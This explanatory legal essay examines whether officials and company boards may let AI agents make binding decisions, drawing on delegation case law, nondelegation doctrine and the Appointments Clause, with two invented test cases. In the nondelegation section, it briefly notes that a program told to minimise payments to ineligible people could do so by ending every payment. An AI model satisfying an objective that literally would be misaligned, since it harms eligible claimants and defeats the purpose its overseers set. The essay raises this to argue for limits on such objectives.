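# Legal limits on letting AI agents make binding decisions in government and companies

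## What it means to hand over a binding decision

Laws give many important decisions to particular people or bodies. A statute may have a minister grant licences, an agency head decide who receives a benefit, or a board of directors manage a company. They have always had help from clerks, deputies and consultants, and for some decades from computer programs. The newer question is whether they may let an AI agent make the decision itself. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks and takes actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a system as an agent when no human approves each action.

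Some government agencies and companies already use AI in making decisions. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* (Dooling and Ascher) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to pick out contracts it saw as unnecessary, and that the Environmental Protection Agency plans to use it in reviewing public comments on proposed rules. US officials have also cancelled federal grants with the help of ChatGPT. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

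### Decisions and preparation

A binding decision changes someone's legal rights or duties, or commits an organisation, without any further approval. The lack of further approval is mainly what distinguishes it from a draft or a recommendation. A draft letter ending a pension has no effect until it is sent, when the payments stop. An analyst's memo urging a takeover is advice, however persuasive, and the company commits itself only when the board votes and someone signs.

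A program can make a binding decision even if the agency using it describes it as an aid. Suppose an agency's rule says that any claimant with a fraud score above 80 loses the payment, and a program calculates the score. The score determines the outcome, because nobody has anything left to decide once it exists. Similarly, if an AI agent sends a valid offer and the supplier accepts, there is a contract, and nobody on the buyer's side has had a second chance to refuse. A decision that can be appealed is still binding, because it stands until someone overturns it.

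### Four arrangements

A human and an AI system can divide the work in roughly four ways. An official who handles liquor licence applications could use any of them.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What makes a refusal binding |
|---|---|---|
| The AI informs | Summarises the police record and the neighbours' letters | The official weighs the material and refuses |
| The AI recommends and a human decides | Proposes a refusal, with reasons | The official adopts the proposal |
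| The AI decides unless a human objects | Writes the refusal and schedules it for Friday | Friday arrives and the official has not stopped it |
| The AI decides alone | Sends the refusal | The AI's output is enough |

When an AI only informs or recommends, nothing happens to the applicant until a human acts. Some systems instead let the AI's decision take effect unless a human objects. Organisations tend to describe this as human oversight, but legally it is probably closer to the AI deciding alone than to a recommendation, because an application can be refused without anyone having opened the file.

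The table describes how systems are designed to work, but practice departs from the design. An official who accepts all 400 recommendations she receives in a day is rubber-stamping, which means formally approving outputs she has not really examined. The contract review at Veterans Affairs could be either rubber-stamping or real review. When the program flags a contract as unnecessary, the flag is a recommendation only if somebody then reads the contract. Even a summary can influence the result, because an AI that leaves out the only letter in the applicant's favour gives the official an incomplete version of the file.

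### The delegate who may not delegate

Delegation occurs when a body grants a power it holds to someone else, as Congress does when it passes a statute that lets a cabinet secretary award benefits. If the secretary then passes that power on to a deputy, that is subdelegation. Private law has a similar relationship, in which one person, the agent, is authorised to act for another, the principal, and to bind them. Calling this person a "legal agent" avoids confusion with AI agents.

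The common law starts from the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". *Catlin v. Bell*, a British case of 1815, illustrates the rule. A woman entrusted a shipment of hats to the master of a ship, who was to sell them for her in the West Indies. He said he could not sell them there, so he passed them to someone else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. He had no proceeds to give her, and the court ruled against him. It found "a special confidence reposed in the defendant", which meant that he had no right to hand the goods to another person and send them somewhere new.

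No salesman, however gifted, could have saved those hats from an earthquake. The shipmaster lost because he had put a person of his own choosing in the place of the person his principal had chosen, and the quality of the substitute did not come into it. (He had also changed the destination, and the court held that against him too, so the case is not a pure test of substitution.)

American courts applied the same rule. In *Warner v. Martin* (1850), a factor (a merchant who sells other people's goods for them) had left his clerk in charge of the business. The clerk sold some of the goods to a merchant who wanted to protect himself from loss. The U.S. Supreme Court let the owner undo the sale, mainly because the buyer knew the factor was about to fail, but also because a factor cannot delegate his authority without the principal's consent.

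Assent therefore cures the problem, and an established custom of the trade may too. Another exception covers tasks that need no judgment. The Illinois case *Eldridge v. Holway* (1857) concerned the delivery of a written notice and an oath that someone had delivered it. The court held that the maxim applies only where a substitute might neglect or injure the principal's interest, and that handing over a notice takes no skill, discretion or judgment. This exception matters for AI because much of what organisations automate is work of this kind, such as posting letters or checking that a form is complete. Whether ending a benefit also qualifies depends on the legal test. Finding out whether a claimant has turned 65 means looking up a date, while deciding whether she is well enough to work takes judgment, and a single statute can include both tests.

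These cases concern cargo and commissions. Public law and company law have adopted the maxim with many exceptions of their own, so a lawyer starts with it but can rarely rely on it alone.

### Why the law cares who decides

Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who also wrote a treatise on agency, explained that the rule exists because a principal chooses an agent for that person's ability and integrity, and may know nothing about a substitute. The same reasoning applies to a cabinet secretary, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and to a director, whom the shareholders elect.

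Only the people who granted a power are entitled to change who holds it. An AI agent might decide more accurately than the secretary's overworked staff, but that is a reason for those people to make the change, not permission for the secretary to make it. Likewise, the shipmaster could not have defended himself by proving that the man in Caracas sold more hats.

The other reasons concern what happens after the decision. A legislature, a court or a shareholders' meeting can make a named decision-maker explain herself, and if the decision was bad enough, she can lose her post or have to pay damages. An organisation can switch off an AI agent, but doing so doesn't compensate the people its decision harmed.

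Argentina's government ran into this difficulty in 2026, when it sent Congress a bill for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run, with human shareholders optional. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) pointed out that a human would still be liable for the company's debts. Critics were not satisfied, because being liable for debts is not the same as being responsible for decisions. In August, Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the government's bloc in the Senate, announced a retreat. A natural or legal person would have to answer for every automated company, so that responsibility would not disappear (iProfesional, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*, 2026). The wording was still under debate, but as described it leaves a gap, because a "legal person" can be another company and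 the chain of responsibility need not end with a human. A month later the plan was still a bill, and Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) took its title from experts who saw the plan as a laboratory of artificial impunity.

All these reasons support requiring a human decision right, not just a signature. This right is a named person's legal power to make or refuse a decision, with the information, time and responsibility that go with it.

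### An AI system is not a legal person

A legal person is anything that can hold its own rights and duties. Humans are natural persons, and companies are juristic persons, which the law creates for convenience. As of early December 2026, US, British, Australian, German and EU law do not treat AI systems as legal persons of either kind. An AI system therefore cannot own property or be a defendant. It also cannot be a legal agent in the strict sense, because agency, in the Australian definition that Blycha and colleagues quote, is an authority "in one person" to create legal relations between a principal and third parties.

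Four American states have bans on AI personhood in force, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026): Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The bans have little immediate effect, since AI systems already had no rights, but they stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. They do not settle whether an AI system may run a company, which is itself a legal person. The commentary opposes such bans because an AI system with assets to lose might have a reason to obey the law. It concedes that this is untested, and that today's language models probably should not have legal personhood.

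Delaware has come closest to a change. Nay, who heads the firm Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, propose a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). The draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would make an AI agent the company's manager. It defines "person" to include an AI agent, but only when the word refers to that manager. The company's sole member, who takes its profits and losses, must be a human or a Delaware business entity.

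Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the plan would nonetheless give the AI agent the rights of a corporation in practice. The plan's wording favours a narrower reading, but an AI agent that runs a company's business and controls its money would have much of what ownership brings. The point is hypothetical for now, since Quinn reported on November 19, 2026, that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature.

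The old maxim is awkward to apply to an AI agent because it forbids a delegate to pass the power to another person, and an AI agent is not a person. One view is that an official who uses an AI agent has not delegated at all. She has used a tool, as she might use a calculator, and the decision remains hers. Another view is that using an AI agent is worse than the delegation in *Catlin v. Bell*, where a human being at least took charge of the hats, because nobody has exercised the judgment that the statute requires. The tool view is convincing when the AI only informs the official, but it is much harder to defend when the AI decides alone and the official does not know that the claimant exists.

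### Two invented cases

Two test cases make it possible to try each legal rule on the same facts. Both are invented.

In Case A, a US benefits agency operates under a statute that says "the Secretary shall determine" who is eligible. The agency wants an AI agent to end payments in 10,000 cases a month. At ten minutes a file, human review of every case would take about 1,670 hours a month, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people. That would be expensive but possible, so the agency would find it hard to argue that it has no choice.

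In Case B, the board of a Delaware company wants an AI agent to approve acquisitions and sign supply contracts of up to $5 million. Companies routinely let employees sign supply contracts, but directors usually vote on acquisitions themselves. Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI commission that such technology could be used to buy companies, Government Technology reported, but she was describing possible uses and did not say whether a board may give up the final decision. It is also uncertain whether the agent's supply contracts would bind the company. In its stock-market filing, quoted by Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the user or the business that deploys it.

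A lawyer would take Case A in this order:

1. What exactly would the AI agent do, and does that step end the payment without further approval?
2. May the Secretary pass on the power to determine eligibility, and if so, only to officials or also to a machine?
3. If a private firm supplies or runs the AI agent, does the Constitution let that firm hold so much government power?
4. What must the agency's own officials consider and explain, whatever software they use?
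5. What can the person who loses the payment demand: notice, a hearing, a human decision-maker?
6. If the agency keeps a human reviewer, does that person really decide?

The question of whether a decision-maker had the legal power to decide comes before questions of fairness, because even a careful, accurate decision can have no legal effect if the wrong person or body made it. Lawyers call such a decision *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the legal power of whoever made it.

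For Case B, the lawyer first asks which decisions the directors must make themselves, and whether handing over the rest is ordinary delegation or abdication, a board's surrender of its duty to manage or direct the company. She then asks whether the directors can delegate to an AI agent, and how closely they must supervise it. Finally, she considers the supplier, who has a signed contract and knows nothing of the board's internal rules. Even if the directors breached their duties by letting the AI agent sign, the contract may still bind the company.

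## Can an official pass this power on?

When a statute gives a decision to "the Secretary", she may often delegate it. A lawyer checks whom the legislature named, then whether the wording allows subdelegation, and then who would receive the power. Judges developed most of these rules for deputies, contractors and state regulators, so applying them to an AI agent requires some argument by analogy.

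### What the wording allows

Small differences in wording can matter. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress wrote that "the Commission shall consider" certain matters when deciding which parts of a telephone network established companies must share with competitors. That phrase gives the job to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Congress used looser wording in a welfare statute, under which unemployment was to be "determined in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary". In *Batterton v. Francis* (1977), the Supreme Court let the Secretary leave some eligibility choices to the states, partly because of this wording.

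Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, compares the two phrases and suggests that the looser one lets an agency build other people's decisions into its standards. He also doubts that a test that depends so much on phrasing can guide agencies well.

Sometimes Congress limits a power to particular officers. Federal wiretap law required approval from the Attorney General or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General's executive assistant could not give that approval. Many statutes, however, name an office without addressing subdelegation, and courts then rely on presumptions.

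### Subordinates and outsiders

The leading American case is *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the FCC. The agency had to determine whether new telephone companies would be "impaired" without access to the established companies' switches. It made a provisional nationwide finding that they would, but authorised state regulators to depart from it after studying their own markets. A company that disliked a state's ruling could ask the FCC to step in, but the FCC did not promise to answer.

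The court held that federal officials may subdelegate to subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. They may subdelegate to outsiders, whether private firms or other governments, only if there is positive evidence that Congress allowed it. In Stephenson's example, an Attorney General with the power to make a determination may normally pass it to her deputy in the Justice Department, but she needs express authority to pass it to anyone outside the department.

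The judges gave two reasons. When a subordinate decides, responsibility clearly stays with the agency, but when an outsider decides, the lines of accountability "may blur". Outsiders may also pursue their own goals, which the court called the "policy drift inherent in any principal-agent relationship". The FCC argued that the task was large and that state regulators had their own role in the field, but neither argument succeeded. Stephenson notes that the court gave no weight to the possibility that the states would decide more accurately, although expertise matters a great deal elsewhere in administrative law. He thinks the loss of accuracy may be worth accepting, because agencies would otherwise be too ready to hand hard choices to others.

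An agency may still involve outsiders in its decisions. It may make a permit depend on someone else's approval, as the federal managers of the Fire Island seashore did when they required drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. It may also hire a contractor to collect facts, or ask outsiders for advice. But the D.C. Circuit warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice, and that a vague claim to final review does not make an unlawful subdelegation lawful.

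The court did not say how much reliance is too much, and one of its own precedents makes the limit harder to identify. In *Tabor v. Joint Board for Enrollment of Actuaries* (1977), a federal board accepted actuaries who had passed an exam run by a private society. The court upheld the arrangement because the board had "superintended" the process "in every respect". But as Stephenson points out, the board had not helped design these exams or reviewed them directly. An agency defending its AI agent would probably cite *Tabor* and argue that it too had chosen the test and let someone else administer it.

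### Must the decision-maker consider the evidence?

If the Secretary keeps the final decision and signs every order herself, how much of the evidence must she know? The main authority is a dispute over the fees that market agencies charged at the Kansas City stockyards, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court four times. The statute required a "full hearing" before the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Court held that the officer who decides must personally consider the evidence and arguments, although assistants could take and sift the testimony. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), it voided the rate order because the market agencies had not had the full hearing.

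The Secretary then made a new order, and a lower court let the market agencies question him about how he had reached it, including how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. The record had 1,340 printed pages, plus thousands of pages of exhibits. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the questioning improper because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence. In 1971 the Court allowed such questioning where there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Officials must still consider the evidence, but a citizen can rarely prove that an official failed to do so.

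An official who signs whatever an AI agent proposes would breach the 1936 duty wherever a statute calls for that kind of hearing, though under the 1941 ruling she may not have to admit it. Computer logs could make the breach easier to prove without questioning her about her thinking, for example by showing that she had each file open for four seconds. A court might order the agency to produce those logs, or it might treat the request as another way of probing her mind.

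### Civil servants who act as the minister

British law reaches a similar result for subordinates by a different route. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an official requisitioned a food company's factory under wartime powers, and the company objected that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, and that constitutionally the official's decision is the minister's own. On this reasoning no subdelegation takes place, so the maxim against it does not apply. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and also for the choice of official if important work went to someone too junior.

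The principle does not apply where Parliament meant the minister to act in person. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that a 1970s order detaining the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams was invalid because a junior minister had considered it instead of the Secretary of State. The judges relied on the seriousness of detention without trial and on wording that distinguished who makes such an order from who may sign it.

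An AI agent may not be able to act as the minister under *Carltona*, because the case concerns responsible officials. An AI agent holds no office, and nobody can discipline it for a careless decision. Lord Greene's point about workload does apply to AI agents, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a system her department runs. But to extend the principle to software, a court would have to conclude that an official's own judgement was never part of what made the arrangement acceptable.

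### The letter in *Pintarich*

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, dealt more directly with whether a decision needs a human mind behind it. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, made up of roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for late payment. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, had authority to do that. According to his note of a phone call, he told Pintarich that the tax had to be paid in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying it would "all be over and done with" after payment, and asked for that in writing to show his bank.

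Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter that he had not read. The letter said the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that was "inclusive of" estimated interest. The bank relied on the letter to lend Pintarich the money, and he paid on the last day. The office then refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90. It later told him that the letter had gone out in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel part of the interest.

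Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again, so the less generous decision of 2016 was beyond its powers. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. But they ruled against him, holding that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked authority to cancel so large a sum.

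The two judges accepted that this might look unfair and that people might find it harder to rely on official letters. They considered the facts "quite unusual" and unlikely to recur often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the expectation that a decision involves human thought may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since several departments already decided cases in bulk by computer. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Celantano was an authorised officer doing his ordinary job, and he had meant to send a letter. If he had dictated a letter, and a typist had made a mistake that he missed because he signed it without reading it, the office could not have disowned it. Kerr also worried about the bank, which had relied on the same letter, and doubted that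 such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work.

In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest, refused permission to appeal because the case had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). The ruling stood, but the High Court did not adopt the majority's reasoning. The Tax Institute's commentator found the question of whether a decision existed intellectually engaging but of practically no help in running a modern tax system. Accountants Daily later reported that the system had not let the officer change the letter's text or its interest calculation. Reading the letter first would have shown him the mistake, but he would have needed another way to correct it.

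The ruling is a limited guide to AI because it concerned a template system that nobody had set up to decide who should pay interest. A later court could decline to apply it to a system that an agency had built to make decisions. Read broadly, though, the majority's requirement means that an AI agent acting alone makes no decision. A claimant whose payments the agent stopped could then argue that they had never legally ended, but the agency could use the same reasoning against a claimant whose application the agent granted, by saying that nobody had approved it.

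The tax office chose to present the officer's evidence about his own thinking, and the case also depended on that evidence. An American agency head could have relied on the 1941 *Morgan* decision to refuse questions about their thinking.

### Instrument or delegate?

Most of these difficulties would disappear if an official who uses AI delegates nothing. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue for that conclusion. They were writing about machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. They developed the argument mainly to answer a constitutional objection and then applied it to statutes that name an official. It goes as follows:

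1. A machine-learning program needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. Officials specify it, so officials set the goal.
2. The program has no interests of its own. Courts distrust handing public power to private parties because those parties may serve themselves, whereas a program pursues the goal that officials gave it.
3. Officials keep control, since they can reject an output, change the specification or "pull the plug".
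4. The program is therefore a measuring tool. An inspector who uses a thermometer to find the right temperature for storing fish has not delegated anything to the thermometer.
5. A statute that gives a decision to "the Secretary" thus leaves her free to rely on such a program, just as she may rely on aides whose work she can override.

In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), the FCC used a private company's audience measurements to apply its limits on radio station ownership. The court found no improper delegation, because the FCC alone still judged what served the public interest.

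Coglianese and Lehr conceded that officials may be unable to monitor a very fast system in real time and may have to correct it afterwards. They also expected courts to defer to an agency's reasonable view that its statute allowed machine learning, but warned that such deference might not last. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Twenty years earlier, the D.C. Circuit had already refused to defer to the FCC on subdelegation.

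The obvious reply is that an AI agent does much more than measure. A thermometer is used to answer one question, which an official has already framed. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents that can find their own way around the internet and increasingly serve as virtual coworkers. If such an agent is told to stop paying people who no longer qualify, it has to decide which records to search, whether to rely on a doctor's letter or an employer's report, and when it has enough evidence. It may also have to choose between the agency's aims of saving money and paying everyone who is eligible, which conflict in doubtful cases. If the instructions don't rank those aims, the agent's decision will in effect put one ahead of the other.

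This reply weakens the first step most. Coglianese and Lehr assumed that people would supply both the goal and the options, and that the program would pick the best option. A general-purpose AI agent usually runs on a language model whose developer set the training objective, and the agency adds instructions in ordinary English. Humans still set the goals, but some of them work for a company, and perhaps none of them has expressed the statutory test mathematically. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for what she calls shadow principals, but she would adapt that law rather than replace it.

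The second and third steps also fit badly with *U.S. Telecom*. The D.C. Circuit feared that the state regulators' decisions would drift from the agency's purposes, but it did not accuse the regulators of self-interest. A system with no interests can drift too if its instructions are loose. On control, the FCC lost even though it had kept the power to review what the states did.

Coglianese and Lehr's fallback, however, is that human subordinates also choose means and weigh evidence, and the Secretary may rely on them. If an AI agent is like a caseworker, its discretion does not prevent the Secretary from relying on it. The strength of this comparison depends on why the law favours subordinates. The D.C. Circuit referred to a "subordinate federal officer or agency", which an AI agent is not, but it justified the rule by saying that responsibility stays with the agency. Software that the agency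 runs on its own instructions fits that justification better than it fits the wording. The thermometer comparison still holds for a program that calculates something an official has defined, but an AI agent that weighs evidence and ends payments should be compared to a delegate. Its supporters need to show why the presumption for human subordinates should cover it.

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, keeps to the earlier position and in some ways goes further. He expects agencies to automate decisions that officials now make with discretion. For example, a system might read medical records and determine whether a disability claimant meets a set probability threshold. He thinks existing law can mostly accommodate this, and that automation might even follow Congress's wishes more faithfully than thousands of officials do. His main reservation is that people must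 still be able to speak to a human and have their predicament acknowledged.

That reservation is more about good administration than legal power. His case for faithfulness depends partly on an algorithm needing a goal "precisely specified in mathematical terms". A system with a probability threshold has such a goal, but an AI agent working from a page of written instructions generally does not.

### The benefits agency

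The statute in Case A provides that "the Secretary shall determine" who is eligible. This wording is closer to the telecommunications statute than to the looser welfare statute in *Batterton*. Nothing in the statute requires her to act in person, so under the American presumption she may leave the 10,000 monthly decisions to her own caseworkers.

She could not hand them to an outside firm whose AI agent ends payments by itself unless Congress had authorised it. A separate constitutional rule also limits giving government power to private parties. If the agency runs the AI agent itself, the thermometer comparison holds for a simple age limit. But if the test is whether a claimant is well enough to work, the agency would be asking a court to treat software as a subordinate official. A court might agree, but existing cases do not require it to.

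The agency might let the AI agent end each payment unless an official objects within a week. That looks like the FCC's plan, under which state rulings could take effect without the FCC's involvement. The D.C. Circuit complained that the FCC's oversight was "neither timely nor assured", and a claimant could say the same of an official who doesn't have to open her file. Her right to appeal might not answer that objection, since the telephone companies could also ask the FCC to step in.

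It would be much safer for the AI agent to make recommendations and for an official to adopt or reject each one. Stephenson thinks the FCC's plan might have survived in that form, even if the FCC had accepted nearly every recommendation, because it would have made an explicit decision each time. That is a generous reading of the judgment, which also forbids rubber-stamping. The agency would be wise to set aside the roughly 1,670 hours a month that real review would take, especially if its statute requires the kind of hearing at issue in *Morgan*.

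A British department could let its civil servants decide as the minister, but it would need new legislation or an extension of *Carltona* before the AI agent could decide alone. In Australia the claimant could rely on *Pintarich*, unless a statute treated the computer's output as an official's decision. She would argue that the letter stopping her payments expressed no decision, because nobody had reached a conclusion about her. The agency's best answer would be that it had set up its AI agent to make decisions, whereas the tax office in *Pintarich* never meant its template to decide anything.

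## Constitutional limits on who may exercise government power

If the benefits agency in Case A has no power to let an AI agent end payments, Congress could grant that power by statute, but the Constitution limits what Congress may authorise. Congress must give guidance on how to use any power it delegates. Private parties may exercise government power only under an agency's supervision, and people with significant federal authority must be appointed in the way the Constitution requires. The leading cases concern federal agencies, coal producers and administrative judges. None involved an AI system, so applying them to AI requires inference.

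### Can an algorithm's objective be an intelligible principle?

The Constitution gives only Congress the power to make federal laws. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a court checks whether Congress has made clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends.

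Statutes nearly always pass the nondelegation test. The Supreme Court has upheld a power to set "fair and equitable" prices, and it has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935. In June 2026 it declined a refrigerants company's request to modify or replace the test, as Law360 reported in *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. Justice Neil Gorsuch has long wanted a stricter test. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with him that broad powers over emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects his solution. A benefits statute that spells out who qualifies would probably survive a stricter test too.

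Coglianese and Lehr concluded that agencies' use of machine learning fits comfortably within this doctrine. A program with a mathematical objective has more exact instructions than an official who must set fair prices. But the principle has to come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by adopting limits of its own. Giving the software a precise objective would therefore not save the benefits statute if it were too vague, and would be unnecessary for this purpose if the statute were clear enough.

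An objective can also be precise and still give poor guidance. If the agency tells a program to minimise the money that goes to ineligible people, the program can achieve this perfectly by ending every payment. The objective also needs a limit, such as a cap on the share of eligible claimants who lose their money by mistake. If Congress has not set the cap, the agency may usually treat it as one of the details, but setting it is still a policy choice that officials should expect to answer for.

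The software's objective would matter more if Congress wrote it into a statute and gave the decision directly to the software. A court that accepts "fair and equitable" as an intelligible principle would probably also accept a formula or a page of ordinary instructions. It would be harder for the court to accept software as the recipient, because the nondelegation doctrine lets Congress enlist the help of another branch of government, and an AI agent is neither a branch nor an official in one.

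### Coal boards and a telephone fund

The private nondelegation doctrine applies when the government gives its power to a party outside the government. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), Congress had let the largest coal producers negotiate minimum wages and maximum hours with mine workers, and the agreed terms would also bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because private businesses would be making rules for their competitors. It held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

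Congress then let regional boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority and surveillance.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) extended the reasoning to a modern contractor. A private nonprofit runs a fund, paid for by telephone companies, that makes communications services affordable. The nonprofit estimates the fund's expenses and passes on projections of the carriers' revenues, and the FCC uses these figures to set the rate carriers must pay. The FCC also appoints the nonprofit's board and approves its budget. The challengers complained that the agency rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. The Court answered that a private party may make recommendations as long as they cannot take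 effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given" that approval is.

The private nondelegation doctrine requires little agency review. Under the FCC's rules, the company's projections counted as approved if the agency did nothing for 14 days, and the scheme still survived constitutional challenge. On this reasoning, an official who approves 400 of a vendor's recommendations a day satisfies the doctrine. She may still break the separate rule in *U.S. Telecom*, which depends on what Congress has authorised.

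The 2025 ruling may also be narrower than its wording suggests. One of the Court's several reasons for finding the company subordinate was that it made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". A later court could therefore read the remark about freely given approval as covering only clerical work, which would exclude deciding whether a claimant is well enough to work. However, the Court had also upheld the coal boards' price proposals, which involved a good deal of judgment.

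### The horseracing cases

The appeals courts disagree about whether a private body may act first and have an agency review its work later. In 2020 Congress empowered a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to oversee it.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the rulemaking part in 2022 because the FTC had no power to reject a rule over a policy disagreement. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC had told them it could not question the Authority's views. Congress then let the FTC change the Authority's rules, and that satisfied both the Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

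They still disagree about enforcement. The Authority and its private contractor can investigate people, search their property and fine them without asking the FTC. An administrative law judge, and then the FTC, can review a penalty afresh, but the penalty takes effect immediately unless one of them suspends it. Judge Duncan's opinion for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) describes a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer and found the buckets, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

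The Fifth Circuit held in June 2026 that such review comes too late. It reasoned that the investigation, the search and the charge are all enforcement, and that a private body has completed them before any official looks at the case. Duncan imagines a city that lets car enthusiasts with radar guns stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the police department reviews the fines, he argues, anyone would say that the enthusiasts enforce the speed limit. He adds that some people will settle for a lower fine, so no official will ever decide their cases. The Authority could also sue for injunctions, and the FTC had no role before or after those suits.

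The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. It relied on the FTC's fresh review of penalties and on the possibility that the FTC would tighten its control, for example by making the Authority ask permission before bringing an enforcement action. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use its rules to redistribute powers that Congress has divided.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the courts treated the standard for facial challenges. Both cases were facial challenges, in which the challenger must show that the statute has no valid application. The Sixth Circuit could therefore uphold the law because some enforcement actions would be lawful, even if others might not be. The Fifth Circuit thought the standard made no difference because the complaint was about who held the power, not how anyone had used it.

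In May 2026, Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to the Court's docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). In August, the federal government asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Supreme Court Report, a website that forecasts which cases the justices will take, gave the government's petition a 62% chance of being granted, compared with about 4% for an ordinary paid petition. Both petitions were still pending in September 2026, and no grant or denial has been reported since.

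### Who counts as an officer?

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates federal officers and the Senate confirms them, although Congress may let the President, the courts or department heads appoint "inferior" officers without Senate confirmation. According to the Congressional Research Service, an officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. Other government workers are employees, and the Clause does not govern their hiring.

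In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an administrative law judge chosen by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined an investment adviser, Raymond Lucia, and barred him from the industry. The Supreme Court held that the SEC's administrative law judges were officers because they held permanent posts and ran hearings much as a trial judge does. They took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions that could become final if the SEC did not review them. The SEC had reviewed Lucia's case and upheld the result, but he still won a new hearing before a different judge with a valid appointment.

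Before *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), administrative patent judges could cancel a patent, and nobody above them in the executive branch could reverse them. The Supreme Court held that inferior officers could not have such unreviewable power. It fixed this by letting the director of the patent office review any of their decisions he chose, without requiring him to review them all.

These rules are meant to keep the person who decides accountable, through her superiors, to an elected President. In June 2026, the Court strengthened the President's control in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended legal protections against removal for the heads of independent agencies (Somin 2026, *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*). An AI agent is easier to remove than any agency head, but it has not been appointed to an office.

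Read literally, the Appointments Clause does not apply to an AI agent, because the agent holds no position established by law and cannot take the oath that the Constitution requires of executive officers. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that appointees who exercise significant federal authority are officers and need a valid appointment. On this second reading, the Clause would bar AI agents from exercising such authority if only officers may exercise it and nobody can appoint an AI agent.

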